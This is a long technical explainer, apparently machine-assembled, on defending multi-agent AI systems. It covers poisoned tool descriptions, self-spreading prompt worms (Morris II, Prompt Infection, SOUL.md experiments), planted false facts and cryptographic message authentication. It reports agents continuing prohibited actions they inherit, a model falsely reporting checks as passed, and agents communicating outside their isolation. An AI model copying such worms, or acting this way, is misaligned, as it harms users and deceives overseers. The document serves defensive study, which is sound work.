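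There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Microsoft counted 99 entries for MCP-related software in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in 2025 and describes tool poisoning as a "live attack surface". But catalogue entries record flaws rather than attacks, and many kinds of flaw have nothing to do with tool descriptions. Microsoft also mentions 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace for OpenClaw, some of which stole passwords while posing as trading bots. These plugins are better evidence that criminals distribute harmful tools to agents' users, but Microsoft doesn't name an organisation that lost money or data because of a poisoned MCP description.

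### Why an encrypted connection to the right server is not enough

TLS and signatures can't protect a payment agent from a compromised exchange-rate server, because the server can sign a false rate and send it from the right address. They can't protect the payment agent from a malicious agent at the other end of a connection either.

A server can work correctly and still give a false answer. For example, a booking service reads room availability from a database, and anyone who can edit that database can falsely mark a hotel as full. An investigator who examined only the server and the connection would find nothing wrong.

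### Matching the check to the fault

| Fault | Check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in an answer | Accept only the necessary fields in a strict format | A false value in the right format |
| An implausible value | Compare it with a range based on earlier values | A false value inside the range |
| A plausible false value | Compare it with an independent source | The same error in both sources |
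| A missing value | Require an explicit failure signal and stop | A false value returned in its place |
| A description that changes after approval | Pin the approved version | Harmful text that was there from the start |
| A description from an impostor | Verify the publisher's signature | A malicious or compromised publisher |

Strict formats work because tools often return more than an agent needs. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes having a language model extract only the required data, in a set format and with logical checks. For an exchange rate, ordinary software can do this by accepting one number and discarding everything else, including any sentences. Filtering is much harder when a tool returns free text, such as a supplier's message.

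A range check limits the loss from a false number. If yesterday's rate was 0.90 and the software accepts changes of up to 2%, it blocks 0.99. An attacker could still get 0.918 through, but on the $6,000 invoice that would cost the company €108 instead of €540. A tighter limit would reduce the loss further but also block more genuine rate changes.

Range checks don't catch a real value that is attributed to the wrong thing. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives the example of a tool that correctly reports the highest revenue, $450,000, but attributes it to the wrong store. A range check also can't distinguish an attacker's bank account number from the merchant's, because both are equally plausible.

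To pin a tool description, the company computes its cryptographic hash when it approves the tool. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. The agent's software recomputes the hash at every connection and, if it differs from the approved one, blocks the tool until someone has read the new text. Microsoft recommends pinning all external tool definitions and reviewing every change to their descriptions as if it were a change to code. Pinning can also keep a company on an old version with security flaws that the new one fixes.

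If the tool runs on the company's own machine, the company can pin the program as well. It can't pin a program on someone else's server, where the operator can change it at any time without changing the description. A signed description proves who published it, so it stops an impostor from offering a fake version of the bank's tool. But the stranger who runs the currency server can sign a poisoned description with a valid key.

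Human approval depends on what the person sees. In one test in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), the agent asked for approval before accepting a malicious code change, but its explanation, based on a fabricated history, made the change look safe. Microsoft therefore recommends writing approval requests from the actual tool call rather than the agent's description of it.

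Telling agents to be careful helps less. Yang and colleagues instructed six models to verify conflicting answers with further tool calls. The share of false search results they repeated fell only from 75.4% to 70.0%, and the share of false calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%. Labelling search results as unreliable had a similarly small effect.

### Checking a bank account against a second source

Suppose the records agent looks up the paper merchant's account number through a supplier-directory API before each payment. The API returns a number ending in 4417. An employee also typed the account number from the company's signed contract with the merchant into an archive that the agents can read but not edit. That number ends in 8052.

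Ordinary software compares the two numbers and holds the payment because they differ. An employee calls the merchant on the phone number in the contract and learns that the account hasn't changed. The company pays the account ending in 8052 and reports the false entry to the directory. If the archive had returned nothing, the software should also have held the payment, since a missing answer is not a match. Software should do the comparison because no text in either answer can override its result.

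The protection depends on how likely the second source is to be wrong when the first one is:

P(both false) = P(first false) × P(second false, given that the first is false)

Suppose each source is wrong in 2% of lookups. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of lookups. Now suppose that half of the first source's errors come from a database that also feeds the second. When the first source is wrong, the second is then also wrong about 51% of the time, so both are wrong in about 1% of lookups, roughly 25 times as often as with independent errors. The shared errors also produce the same false number in both sources, so comparing them shows a match.

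Two sources can look separate and still share an origin. A second directory may copy its entries from the first. The company's supplier table may contain a number that the records agent once took from the first directory. An attacker with the merchant's password may have changed its details in several directories. Calling the merchant doesn't help if the employee takes the phone number from the false directory entry.

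Tao and Yin's experiments show that checking an answer again does little good without new evidence. On 24 tasks with public data, each run twice, they gave agents a false first answer and then a second chance. When the data was clean the second time, agents that started over were right in all 48 runs, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47. When the second set of data was also corrupted, neither group was right in any run.

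A check also has to test the right thing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task where Gemini 3 Flash had to reconcile heart-rate data with location records. The model called a verification tool that didn't assess whether the locations were plausible, then reported that the timestamps were verified and fully aligned. A payment agent could make the same mistake with a tool that only confirms that an account number is valid. An attacker's account number would pass, so the company needs to check that the account belongs to the merchant.

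To check whether two sources are independent, the company has to trace each entry back to the person or document it came from. The archived contract counts as independent as long as nobody updates it from the directory or an unconfirmed email. When the merchant really does change banks, the contract will be out of date, and the software will hold a legitimate payment until someone makes the call.

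## How does poisoned content spread from one agent to many?

A false bank account number that enters through one email or one tool answer can end up in the work of every agent in a system. It can spread in three ways:

- **Self-copying instructions.** An instruction tells the agent that reads it to put the same instruction into its own output. The next agent reads that output and does the same.
- **False claims.** An agent believes a claim and repeats it in the course of its ordinary work. Nobody has told it to spread anything.
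- **Harmful results.** An agent does something harmful, and other agents use the result. If the payment agent sends €4,800 to a thief and the bank confirms the transfer, another agent may take the confirmation as proof that the account is correct.

A self-copying instruction is the most fragile of these, because it stops spreading if the inbox agent summarises the email and leaves the instruction out. A false account number is passed on in any summary that includes it.

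### A simple model of spread

Suppose an affected agent reaches k others, and each of them adopts the content and passes it on with probability p. The expected number of new cases per affected agent is:

R = kp

With k = 5 and p = 0.3, R is 1.5. One case leads on average to 1.5 new ones, those lead to 2.25, and the number of new cases keeps growing. If p is 0.1 instead, R is 0.5, and the average number of new cases halves at each step. The expected total is then 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 cases, including the first.

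These are averages. Even with R = 1.5, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that none of the first five agents passes the content on, and about a 32% chance that the spread eventually dies out.

The calculation assumes that the agents decide independently, which is unrealistic for copies of one model with the same standing instructions. A message that convinces one copy will probably convince the others. In the extreme case, p = 0.1 could mean that one message in ten convinces every copy and the other nine convince none. The first step still produces 0.5 new cases on average, but a message that works spreads to 5 agents, then 25, then 125, and so on.

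| Expected new cases at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, independent | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| p = 0.1, independent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| p = 0.1, all copies react alike | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

In the last case, poisoned content could spread even if a company measured p = 0.1. An attacker could also try many messages and keep the one that works.

p can also vary. An agent may doubt a claim from one agent but accept it from three. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) accounts for this by making an agent's chance of adopting a falsehood depend on how many of the agents it reads from already hold it. The number of agents reached also changes, because a system eventually runs out of unaffected agents and someone may correct an affected one. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines k as the number of handoffs an agent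 makes before it recovers or someone isolates it. If an agent makes one handoff an hour and p is 0.3, correcting it after three hours instead of five lowers R from 1.5 to 0.9.

### Morris II, a worm for email assistants

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one out of text and called it Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. It targets email assistants that save incoming mail in a vector database and retrieve related messages when they write a new one.

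The attacker sends an email containing text meant to make the model obey, an order to copy the whole passage, and a harmful task. The recipient's assistant saves it. When the recipient later asks for a draft, the software retrieves the email along with others. The model then copies the passage into the draft and adds private details from the other emails. Once the recipient sends the draft, the next person's assistant saves it too. The private details go only to the person the draft was sent to, not to the attacker.

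Cohen and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and the mailboxes of 20 employees of the energy company Enron, whose emails are public. Each mailbox held 100 real emails and the worm. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails at a time, about 20% of replies and expanded drafts contained both the copied passage and private details. The rate was lower when the assistant had only a subject line. With p = 0.2 in the simple model, R exceeds 1 when an affected assistant writes to more than five people who use similar assistants and don't yet have the worm.

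The rate would probably be lower in real mailboxes. Retrieving twenty emails meant retrieving a fifth of each test mailbox, so few other emails could crowd the worm out of the context. The worm also opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron, which made it resemble the company's other mail. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, when the software retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it included this version 77.1% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a version that opened with greetings.

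A second test followed the worm through 20 mailboxes in a row, assuming that each assistant retrieved it. The success rate for copying and leaking stayed above 90% up to the 11th mailbox, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th. The worm can therefore survive many rounds of copying once models read it, and getting retrieved is the harder step.

All of this happened in a laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes it as a demonstration of feasibility rather than a worm observed on public email systems.

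### Prompt Infection, inside one system

Morris II moved between different people's assistants. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested whether a self-copying instruction could spread from an agent that reads outside documents to agents that never do. They set up a line of agents in which the first read an email, PDF or web page and the rest planned, summarised, edited and wrote. The instruction also gave the agents different tasks. To steal data, for example, one agent had to fetch records and another write the code that sent them out.

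One experiment compared a self-copying instruction with an ordinary injected instruction that told the first agent what to say to the second. When every agent could read the full message history, self-copying raised the success rate for scams, malicious links and manipulated content by about 14% with GPT-4o and 209% with GPT-3.5. For data theft, self-copying became a disadvantage as the number of agents grew, apparently because copying the instruction interfered with an already complicated task.

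Self-copying mattered more when agents saw only part of the history. The self-copying injection's success rate was about 20% lower than when agents shared the full history, because a single agent that failed to copy the instruction stopped it from spreading further. But the ordinary injection rarely got past the second agent.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. They replaced one agent's instructions with the self-copying text, which reached every agent in an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and 6.3 turns in a town of 20. Their percentages imply about 11 turns for 50 agents. The text spread quickly at first, then slowed as fewer unaffected agents remained.

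Whether the text reached everyone or almost no one depended on how the memory software ranked it. Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. The text included a request for the highest rating, and GPT-4o gave it that rating every time. Without the request, GPT-4o rated the text 1.94 out of 10 on average, and the infection died out after three turns.

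### Whether newer models still copy instructions

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues found in *Mind Viruses* (August 2026) that self-copying text still works on some current models and not at all on others. They tested texts that contained ideas and texts that contained instructions to take a particular action. A language model generated many variants of each text, and the researchers repeatedly kept the ones that spread best.

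In one setting, two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their contexts, keeping only what they had written to files. The researchers placed a text in the first agent's SOUL.md, a file that the software loads into the system prompt. That agent then met agents that had not seen the text, and those that became affected went on to meet others. The actions ranged from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files.

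The first agent passed the text on in 61% of encounters. Among later agents, 88% saved it in SOUL.md, and these passed it on 55% of the time. Agents that saved it elsewhere passed it on only 17% of the time. Together, these rates make p about 0.5, so an agent would have to meet only slightly more than two others for R to exceed 1. These figures are for the texts that spread best, so an attacker's first attempt would probably do worse.

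Claude Sonnet 4.6 never spread these texts. Even when the researchers put one in its own SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. So Lee and Tiwari's warning that stronger models aren't automatically safer still holds.

Whether agents adopt an idea depends on the idea as well as the model. In a team of six coding agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not adopt an ideology of AI supremacy, but both took up harmless causes such as protecting whales. A team running on Gemini 3 Flash adopted the harmful ideology too, and some of its agents wrote programs to spread it.

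Circumstances affected how readily the text spread as much as the choice of model did. Agents with no task or defined role were more susceptible, while those with work to do often forgot to pass the text on. A paragraph in SOUL.md warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission, even after the researchers tried to write texts that could overcome it. Some agents that had been given the warning persuaded affected agents to remove the text.

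Papadopoulos and colleagues failed to produce a text that spread well through posts on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. The one partial success relied on an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md directly, as an ordinary computer virus might. They also examined Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts to spread such texts but no evidence that any had been very successful.

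Poisoned content may spread better through shared files than through conversation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration in which a self-copying instruction spread between AI coding assistants through git repositories, where programmers store and exchange code. Developers routinely copy whole repositories, so the instruction can spread without a model having to reproduce it word for word.

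A model that resists worms may still accept false facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never passed on a self-copying text in this experiment, but in the MemGhost tests it often saved false memories from emails and later acted on them. The two experiments used different agents, but the difference is plausible because an order to copy a message to everyone is easier to recognise as an attack than a supplier's new account number.

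### How false claims lose their source

As the false notice about the paper merchant's bank moves from the inbox agent to the supplier table, each summary includes only what the next agent needs for its task. The summaries first omit the sender's address, then the fact that the notice was only a claim. A reporting agent may later write that all supplier details are up to date.

Agents can also lose track of how many independent sources support a claim. An agent that finds the same account number in the table and in a quarterly report may count two confirmations, although both come from one email. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this kind of repetition as a cause of cascades, along with agents treating each other's outputs as premises and storing unverified claims.

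Papadopoulos and colleagues observed that a message can change greatly when agents put it in their own words. After several handovers, a text promoting American dominance had become a statement about the agents' dependence on the type of computer they ran on. The instruction to pass it on survived, so the text kept spreading with different content. The texts that kept their meaning usually included an instruction to copy them exactly. This experiment measured changes in content, not the loss of sources, so it supports the account above only indirectly.

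Exact copying also makes a worm easier to catch. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that looks for similarities between what a model reads and what it writes. It caught every copy of Morris II and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless cases. Such a filter has much less similarity to detect when each agent rewords a false claim before passing it on.

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies false claims that carry no instruction to spread them. The attacker supplies one agent to a shared chatroom and can alter that agent's model, but can't change any agent's prompts, including its own. The attacker first trains the model to prefer answers backed by detailed evidence, even invented evidence, and then edits one layer to replace a particular fact with a false one. The agent states the falsehood as fact and argues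 for it.

Ju and colleagues tried this with three open models, Vicuna, Llama 3 and Gemma. Other agents adopted the false facts, increasingly so as the conversation went on. Claims designed to provoke conflict spread slightly less well. The altered models scored about as well as before on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, so a general test of ability wouldn't reveal the change.

Every agent in the chatroom could read the altered agent's messages, so it is hard to separate that agent's direct influence from repetition by honest agents. Ju and colleagues' memory test is more informative because some honest agents saved the chat and retrieved it in later conversations, and the false claims kept spreading after the altered agent had gone.

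Removing a malicious agent is not enough to remove its false claims, because honest agents can keep repeating them. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) introduced false claims through messages and simulated web articles. Honest agents could remember a claim and republish it, which gave other agents new material that seemed to support it. This could keep the claim circulating after the agents that invented it had withdrawn. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) also found that honest agents may keep relaying false evidence after the deceiver has left.

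### Harmful work that another agent continues

An agent may be more willing to continue harmful work than to start it. Wu and colleagues tested this in 20 scenarios, including a software release, a financial task and a cloud recovery. A Qwen model modified to weaken its refusals began each task and stopped just before a prohibited action. The researchers then gave the agent under test this record, presented as its own earlier work, and told it only to continue.

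Across four model set-ups, agents carried out a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and 40% to 95% of inherited tasks. They also carried out the action 5 to 45 percentage points more often when they inherited the task than when they were asked directly. Each set-up ran each scenario only once per condition, so 5% represents a single case. The inherited record contained more than most agents would receive from another agent, including the harmful request and the action about to be taken. Wu and colleagues tested only one handover and didn't show that the harm would spread further.

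Agents can pass work to one another even when nobody has connected them. Wu and colleagues write that METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, even though they were meant to be isolated. This shows agents influencing one another through a shared store, but it does not involve poisoning by an outsider.

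Wu and colleagues also checked the isolation of publicly available software for testing agents. One program, mini-SWE-agent, runs each agent in a separate container, a walled-off environment on the same computer, but the containers shared a network by default. The researchers started a small service in one container and, from a second, read three newly created pieces of text. They had to supply the address, so the test shows that a path exists but not that agents would find it. Switching off the second container's network access closed the path.

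### When discussion corrects errors and when it amplifies them

One argument for using several agents is that they can catch each other's mistakes, and there is some evidence for this. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, each agent held part of the evidence, and honest groups could recover the facts by combining their parts. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents* (Huang et al., 2024) found that groups coped better with faulty agents when members challenged one another's outputs or an inspector reviewed the messages.

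But in *When Truth Is Distributed*, one deceptive agent that held a key piece of evidence seriously disrupted the groups. The other agents couldn't check that evidence, and they adopted and repeated it. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the groups less likely to agree on the false answer, but left them uncertain rather than leading them to the right one. That uncertainty could still help the purchasing company if its software held every payment the agents disagreed on.

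Discussion is most likely to correct an error when at least one agent has independent evidence or can redo the work, and the others see that evidence. This fits the experiments with altered messages, where debaters who could redo the work were hard to mislead. If all the agents depend on one source, discussion gives them more chances to repeat its errors, and a vote can repeat them too.

How agents are connected determines which of them receive an objection and which receive only the false claim. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' coding team, ideas spread much less when the affected agent could message only one other agent, who then had to persuade the rest. The same bottleneck would also limit the spread of a correction. As with Agent-in-the-Middle, the structure alone doesn't determine the outcome.

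In the purchasing company, an agent with access to the archived contract could end a discussion of the merchant's account with one message, if the other agents gave the contract more weight than their agreement with each other.

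## How does message authentication work between agents?

The agent with the archived contract can correct the others only if they can tell its messages from an impostor's. Message authentication uses cryptography to check that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since.

### Hashes, shared keys and key pairs

A hash function can fingerprint a message. SHA-256, a common one, always produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who changes €4,800 to €9,800 in a message can replace the hash too.

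A message authentication code prevents this by adding a secret key that only the sender and the recipient hold. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message and attaches it. The recipient repeats the calculation and compares the tags. HMAC is the standard way to build such a code from a hash function:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

- m is the message and K is the secret key.
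- H is the hash function, such as SHA-256.
- K′ is the key adjusted to the block size of H, which is 64 bytes for SHA-256. A shorter key gets zeros at the end, and a longer one goes through H first.
- ipad and opad are two fixed strings of the same size. The first repeats the hexadecimal byte 36 and the second repeats 5C.
- ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.
- ‖ joins two strings.

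The formula uses H twice because the simpler version, H(K ‖ m), allows forgery when H is SHA-256. An attacker who sees the tag for one message can continue the calculation from that tag and get a valid tag for the same message with extra text at the end, without knowing the key. The outer hash prevents this.

A digital signature uses two keys. The sender signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In the family of schemes that includes Ed25519, the private key is a large secret number x, and the public key is X = xG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Computing X from x is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to go back. To sign m, the sender picks a secret number r, different for every message, and computes:

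R = rG

s = r + H(R ‖ X ‖ m) · x

The signature is the pair (R, s). The recipient checks that:

sG = R + H(R ‖ X ‖ m) · X

The two sides match because sG equals rG plus the hash times xG. The recipient needs only public values to check this. If the attacker changes m, the hash changes and the equation no longer holds.

HMAC is simpler and faster than signatures, and it works well between two agents that trust each other. Signatures are better when a message has many readers. If each pair among 50 agents shared its own HMAC key, they would need 1,225 keys, compared with 50 key pairs for signatures. The agents could all share one HMAC key instead, but then any of them could forge messages from any other.

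Signatures are also better when someone may have to prove later who wrote a message. If the orchestrator and the payment agent share an HMAC key, either could have produced the tag on a disputed order. An auditor can trace a signature to the orchestrator's key but can't rule out that someone stole the key.

### Signing and checking one payment order

Suppose the orchestrator sends this order:

| Field | Value |
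|---|---|
| Sender | Orchestrator |
| Recipient | Payment agent |
| Task number | 2207 |
| Sequence number | 58 |
| Time | 15 June 2026, 10:00 UTC |
| Expiry | 15 June 2026, 10:05 UTC |
| Body | Pay €4,800 to the account ending in 8052 for invoice 311 |

The sequence number counts the orders from this sender to this recipient. The orchestrator's software prepares the order in three steps:

1. It takes the payment details from the model's output and fills in the other fields itself, so the model can't choose the sender's name or the sequence number.
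2. It writes all seven fields in a canonical form, in which the same content always produces the same bytes.
3. It signs those bytes with the orchestrator's private key and attaches the signature and the key's ID.

The canonical form matters because two programs can write the same data differently. The documentation for Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software library, gives the example of Rust and Python tools that put fields in different orders. Without a canonical form, the recipient could compute different bytes from a genuine message and reject it.

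The payment agent's software then makes four checks before it acts on the order:

1. It looks up the public key on file for the orchestrator and verifies the signature. It doesn't trust a key just because the key came with the message.
2. It confirms that the recipient field names the payment agent.
3. It confirms that the order hasn't expired.
4. It confirms that the sequence number is higher than the last one it accepted from the orchestrator, and saves the new number.

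The table shows what happens in three attacks. The software stops at the first failure.

| Attack | Signature | Recipient | Expiry | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the amount to €9,800 | Fails | | | |
| Resend the original order at 10:02 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Send the order to a subsidiary's payment agent | Passes | Fails | | |

Changing the amount invalidates the signature, and the attacker can't make a new one without the private key. The resent order is an exact copy, so its signature is valid, but the payment agent rejects it because it has already accepted number 58. After 10:05, the order would also fail the expiry check.

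In the third attack, the subsidiary's payment agent also takes orders from this orchestrator, but the last one it accepted was number 31. Number 58 therefore looks new, and the agent can tell that the order was meant for another agent only by checking the recipient field. The signature has to cover that field, or the attacker could change it to name the subsidiary's agent.

The software must verify an order's signature before saving its sequence number. Otherwise, an attacker could send a forged order numbered 1,000,000, and the payment agent would reject every genuine order after it. The software also has to save the last number permanently, because a payment agent that lost it in a restart would accept order 58 again until that order expired. If two copies of an order arrive at the same moment, the software must not let both pass the check before it saves the number.

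Orders can also arrive out of sequence without any attack. If order 59 arrives before order 58, a rule that each number must be higher than the last rejects 58. Software can instead store each accepted number until that order expires, and reject only repeats. If ten orders arrive each minute and each is valid for five minutes, the software stores about 50 numbers at a time.

When the orchestrator gets no reply, it may need to send an order again. If it resends order 58 unchanged, the payment agent can return the earlier result without paying twice. But if it creates order 59 for the same invoice, all four checks pass. The payment agent should therefore also check whether the company has already paid invoice 311.

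An attacker who controls the message queue can still delete an order or delay it for a few minutes. The payment agent will detect a deleted order only when the next one arrives and reveals a gap in the sequence numbers.

### Signing records in a shared store

The records agent can sign each row of the supplier table in the same way. The signature should cover the supplier's name, the account number, the author and a version number. Without the name, an attacker who can edit the table could copy one supplier's signed account number into another supplier's row.

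Suppose version 1 of the paper merchant's row lists an account ending in 2960. A thief gets into that account, so the merchant opens a new one ending in 8052, and the records agent signs version 2 of the row. The thief, who also has write access to the database, can't sign a new version but can restore version 1. Its signature is still valid, so the next payment goes to the account the thief controls.

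A reader can detect this rollback only if it knows the current version number from somewhere the thief can't change. The payment agent could remember the highest version it has seen for each supplier, but this fails if the agent is new or never read version 2. A separate service could store the current version numbers, so that the thief would have to compromise both the service and the database. A signed list of version numbers in the same database isn't enough, because the thief can restore an old list along with the old row.

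A company can protect a large table with one hash by using a Merkle tree. The software hashes every row, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains. Changing, deleting or restoring any row changes that final hash, which the company keeps in the separate service. To check one row out of 1,000, a reader needs about ten other hashes rather than the whole table.

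Rollback protection complicates the cleanup of a poisoned store. A backup from February looks exactly like a rollback attack, so the software will reject it. Staff have to approve the restored rows, and the records agent then has to sign them again with new version numbers.

### Mutual TLS and message brokers

Mutual TLS authenticates a connection rather than a message. In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. It presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a certain name. It also signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client does the same. The two sides also agree on temporary keys to encrypt everything that follows and detect changes to it.

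Because each connection has its own temporary keys, an attacker can't normally record an encrypted order from one connection and replay it in another. An exception is early data, an optional TLS 1.3 feature that lets a client send a request before the opening exchange finishes.

Like ordinary TLS, mutual TLS ends at a broker, so the payment agent can verify only that the broker delivered the order. A database creates the same problem. The records agent can prove its identity when it writes a row, but a payment agent that reads the row later must rely on the database's record of who wrote it.

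| | Mutual TLS | Signature on the message |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity it proves | The program at the other end of the connection | The holder of the signing key |
| Keeps the content secret | Yes, from others on the network | No |
| Still works after a broker or database | No | Yes |
| Can show later who wrote the message | No | Yes |
| Stops replay | Yes, with the early-data exception | Only with sequence numbers or a similar record |

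A company with a broker therefore needs both. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, a short guide that relies largely on vendors' pages, recommends mutual TLS between the parties and an API gateway as a single entry point. The gateway usually ends the client's TLS connection and opens another to the agent, so it creates the same gap as a broker.

Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* describes a product that sends A2A messages through a broker. The system's entry point signs a token for each task, and each message carries the token for its task. The token can show a recipient that the task started legitimately. Such a token protects the amount in a payment order only if the signed part includes the order or its hash.

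### Issuing, rotating and revoking keys

A valid signature shows only that someone used a certain key, so the company running the agents also needs a reliable record of which key belongs to which agent. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its credentials during setup and rejecting any role that an agent merely claims for itself. For high-risk systems, it also recommends that every message between agents include an identity claim that the recipient can verify.

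At the purchasing company, an administrator's setup program would generate a key pair for each agent and enter the public key in a register with the agent's name and permitted role. The register needs as much protection as the private keys, because an attacker who can enter a new key under the orchestrator's name can impersonate the orchestrator without stealing its private key.

Key rotation replaces keys at regular intervals, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful. The payment agent first receives the orchestrator's new public key, and then the orchestrator starts signing with the new private key. The payment agent stops accepting the old key once the last order signed with it has expired. For payment orders, the changeover takes about five minutes.

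Key rotation is harder for stored records because the supplier table may contain rows that the records agent signed years ago. The company could keep the old public key only for rows dated before the rotation, but a thief with the old private key could backdate a false row. It is safer to check all the rows during the rotation and sign them again with the new key.

If someone steals a key, the company has to revoke it immediately. Agents that keep copies of public keys will still accept messages signed with the stolen key until they next check the register. If they check once a day, the thief may be able to use the key for up to 24 hours after it is revoked. Short-lived credentials reduce this delay, but the service that issues them must be available more often.

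OWASP also warns that machine accounts and agents' API keys may lack the session-based oversight that applies when people log in, which makes misuse more likely.

### Keeping keys and checks away from the model

A private key should never enter a model's context. The model could repeat it in an answer, save it to memory or follow an injected instruction to send it to someone. The software around the model can instead pass a finished order to a separate signing program, which returns only the signature. RAND recommends storing keys and tokens in a vault, a service that controls and records access to them. A hijacked model can still submit a bad order for signing, but it can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

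Ordinary code should also verify signatures. A language model can't reliably do the long calculations involved, and an attacker might fool it by writing in the message that the signature is valid. The code should check the message before any of it enters the model's context, and should itself add the label that identifies the sender.

The developer kits for A2A already work this way. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the Python kit's verification function raises an error if a signature is missing or invalid. The program then stops unless the programmer has written it to continue.

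A program that compares a submitted token with the secret one character by character, and stops at the first difference, takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right. An attacker who can measure this precisely could work out the secret token one character at a time. Ghumare therefore advises comparing tokens in constant time, so that the comparison takes equally long wherever the first difference is.

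### What A2A and MCP require

A2A establishes identity mostly through the connection and the credentials sent with each request. MCP takes a similar approach for tools. The table summarises their main identity provisions, based on the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

| | A2A, version 1.0 | MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
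| Required | Encryption in production; authentication of every request by the method the agent has declared; an authorisation check on every operation | If a server uses MCP's authorisation system: a token in every HTTP request, and a check that the token is meant for this server |
| Recommended | Checking the server's TLS certificate; verifying a signature on the Agent Card before trusting it; rotating credentials and being able to revoke them | Following the authorisation rules when a server supports authorisation over HTTP |
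| Optional | Signing the Agent Card; detecting repeated messages | Authorisation itself |

Neither set of rules requires ordinary messages to be signed. AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial wiki, lists mutual TLS among the authentication methods an A2A agent can choose. A2A also lets developers attach extra data to messages through extensions, so two companies could add signatures if they agreed on the format.

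An A2A payment agent could follow the specification and still pay twice if a compromised broker resent an order. Every message has an ID that agents may use to detect duplicates, but the specification doesn't require them to.

In A2A, a remote agent can report progress on long tasks by sending notifications to a web address that the client has registered. The remote agent must include credentials, and the client must check them. The client should also confirm that the notification concerns a task it created. Ghumare points out that A2A explicitly allows the same notification to arrive more than once, so the client should not repeat its effect, for example by recording a payment twice. This also protects the client against replayed notifications. He recommends a different token for each registration, so that a stolen token exposes only one registration.

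A2A clients get their credentials outside the protocol. Red Hat (2025) stresses that nobody should publish them in an Agent Card. If an agent needs another credential during a task, it can pause and ask the client for one. The specification's preferred method is again a separate secure channel, because a credential passed through a chain of agents is exposed to every agent in it. Ghumare adds that the pause itself doesn't authorise anything, and that a credential given for one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages.

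When an MCP server uses authorisation over HTTP, the client first obtains a token that names that server. The server must reject tokens meant for any other server and must not pass them on. If the payment agent sent the currency server a token issued for it, the currency server's operator couldn't use that token at the bank. The recipient field protects a payment order in the same way.

But the token is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it, and it isn't tied to the content of a request. Until it expired, a thief, such as someone who controls a broker, could attach it to an order for a different amount. A signature on the original order would not be valid for the changed one.

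MCP's authorisation rules don't apply to servers that run on the agent's own machine and communicate through standard input and output. Those servers take their credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. An agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to read these settings, which would put the credentials in its context.

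Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists the removal of sessions in the July revision, which affects replay because a server can no longer rely on the protocol to connect one request to the next. A server that needs to keep information between requests issues a handle, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. Models normally fill in those arguments, so a server shouldn't accept a handle as proof of identity. A bank that wants to recognise repeated orders has to keep its own record of them.

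### Signed Agent Cards

Before one A2A agent contacts another, it reads the other's Agent Card. This file describes the agent, its abilities, the address for requests and the authentication it requires. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, someone who alters the card can redirect requests to another host, remove an authentication requirement or advertise abilities that the agent doesn't have.

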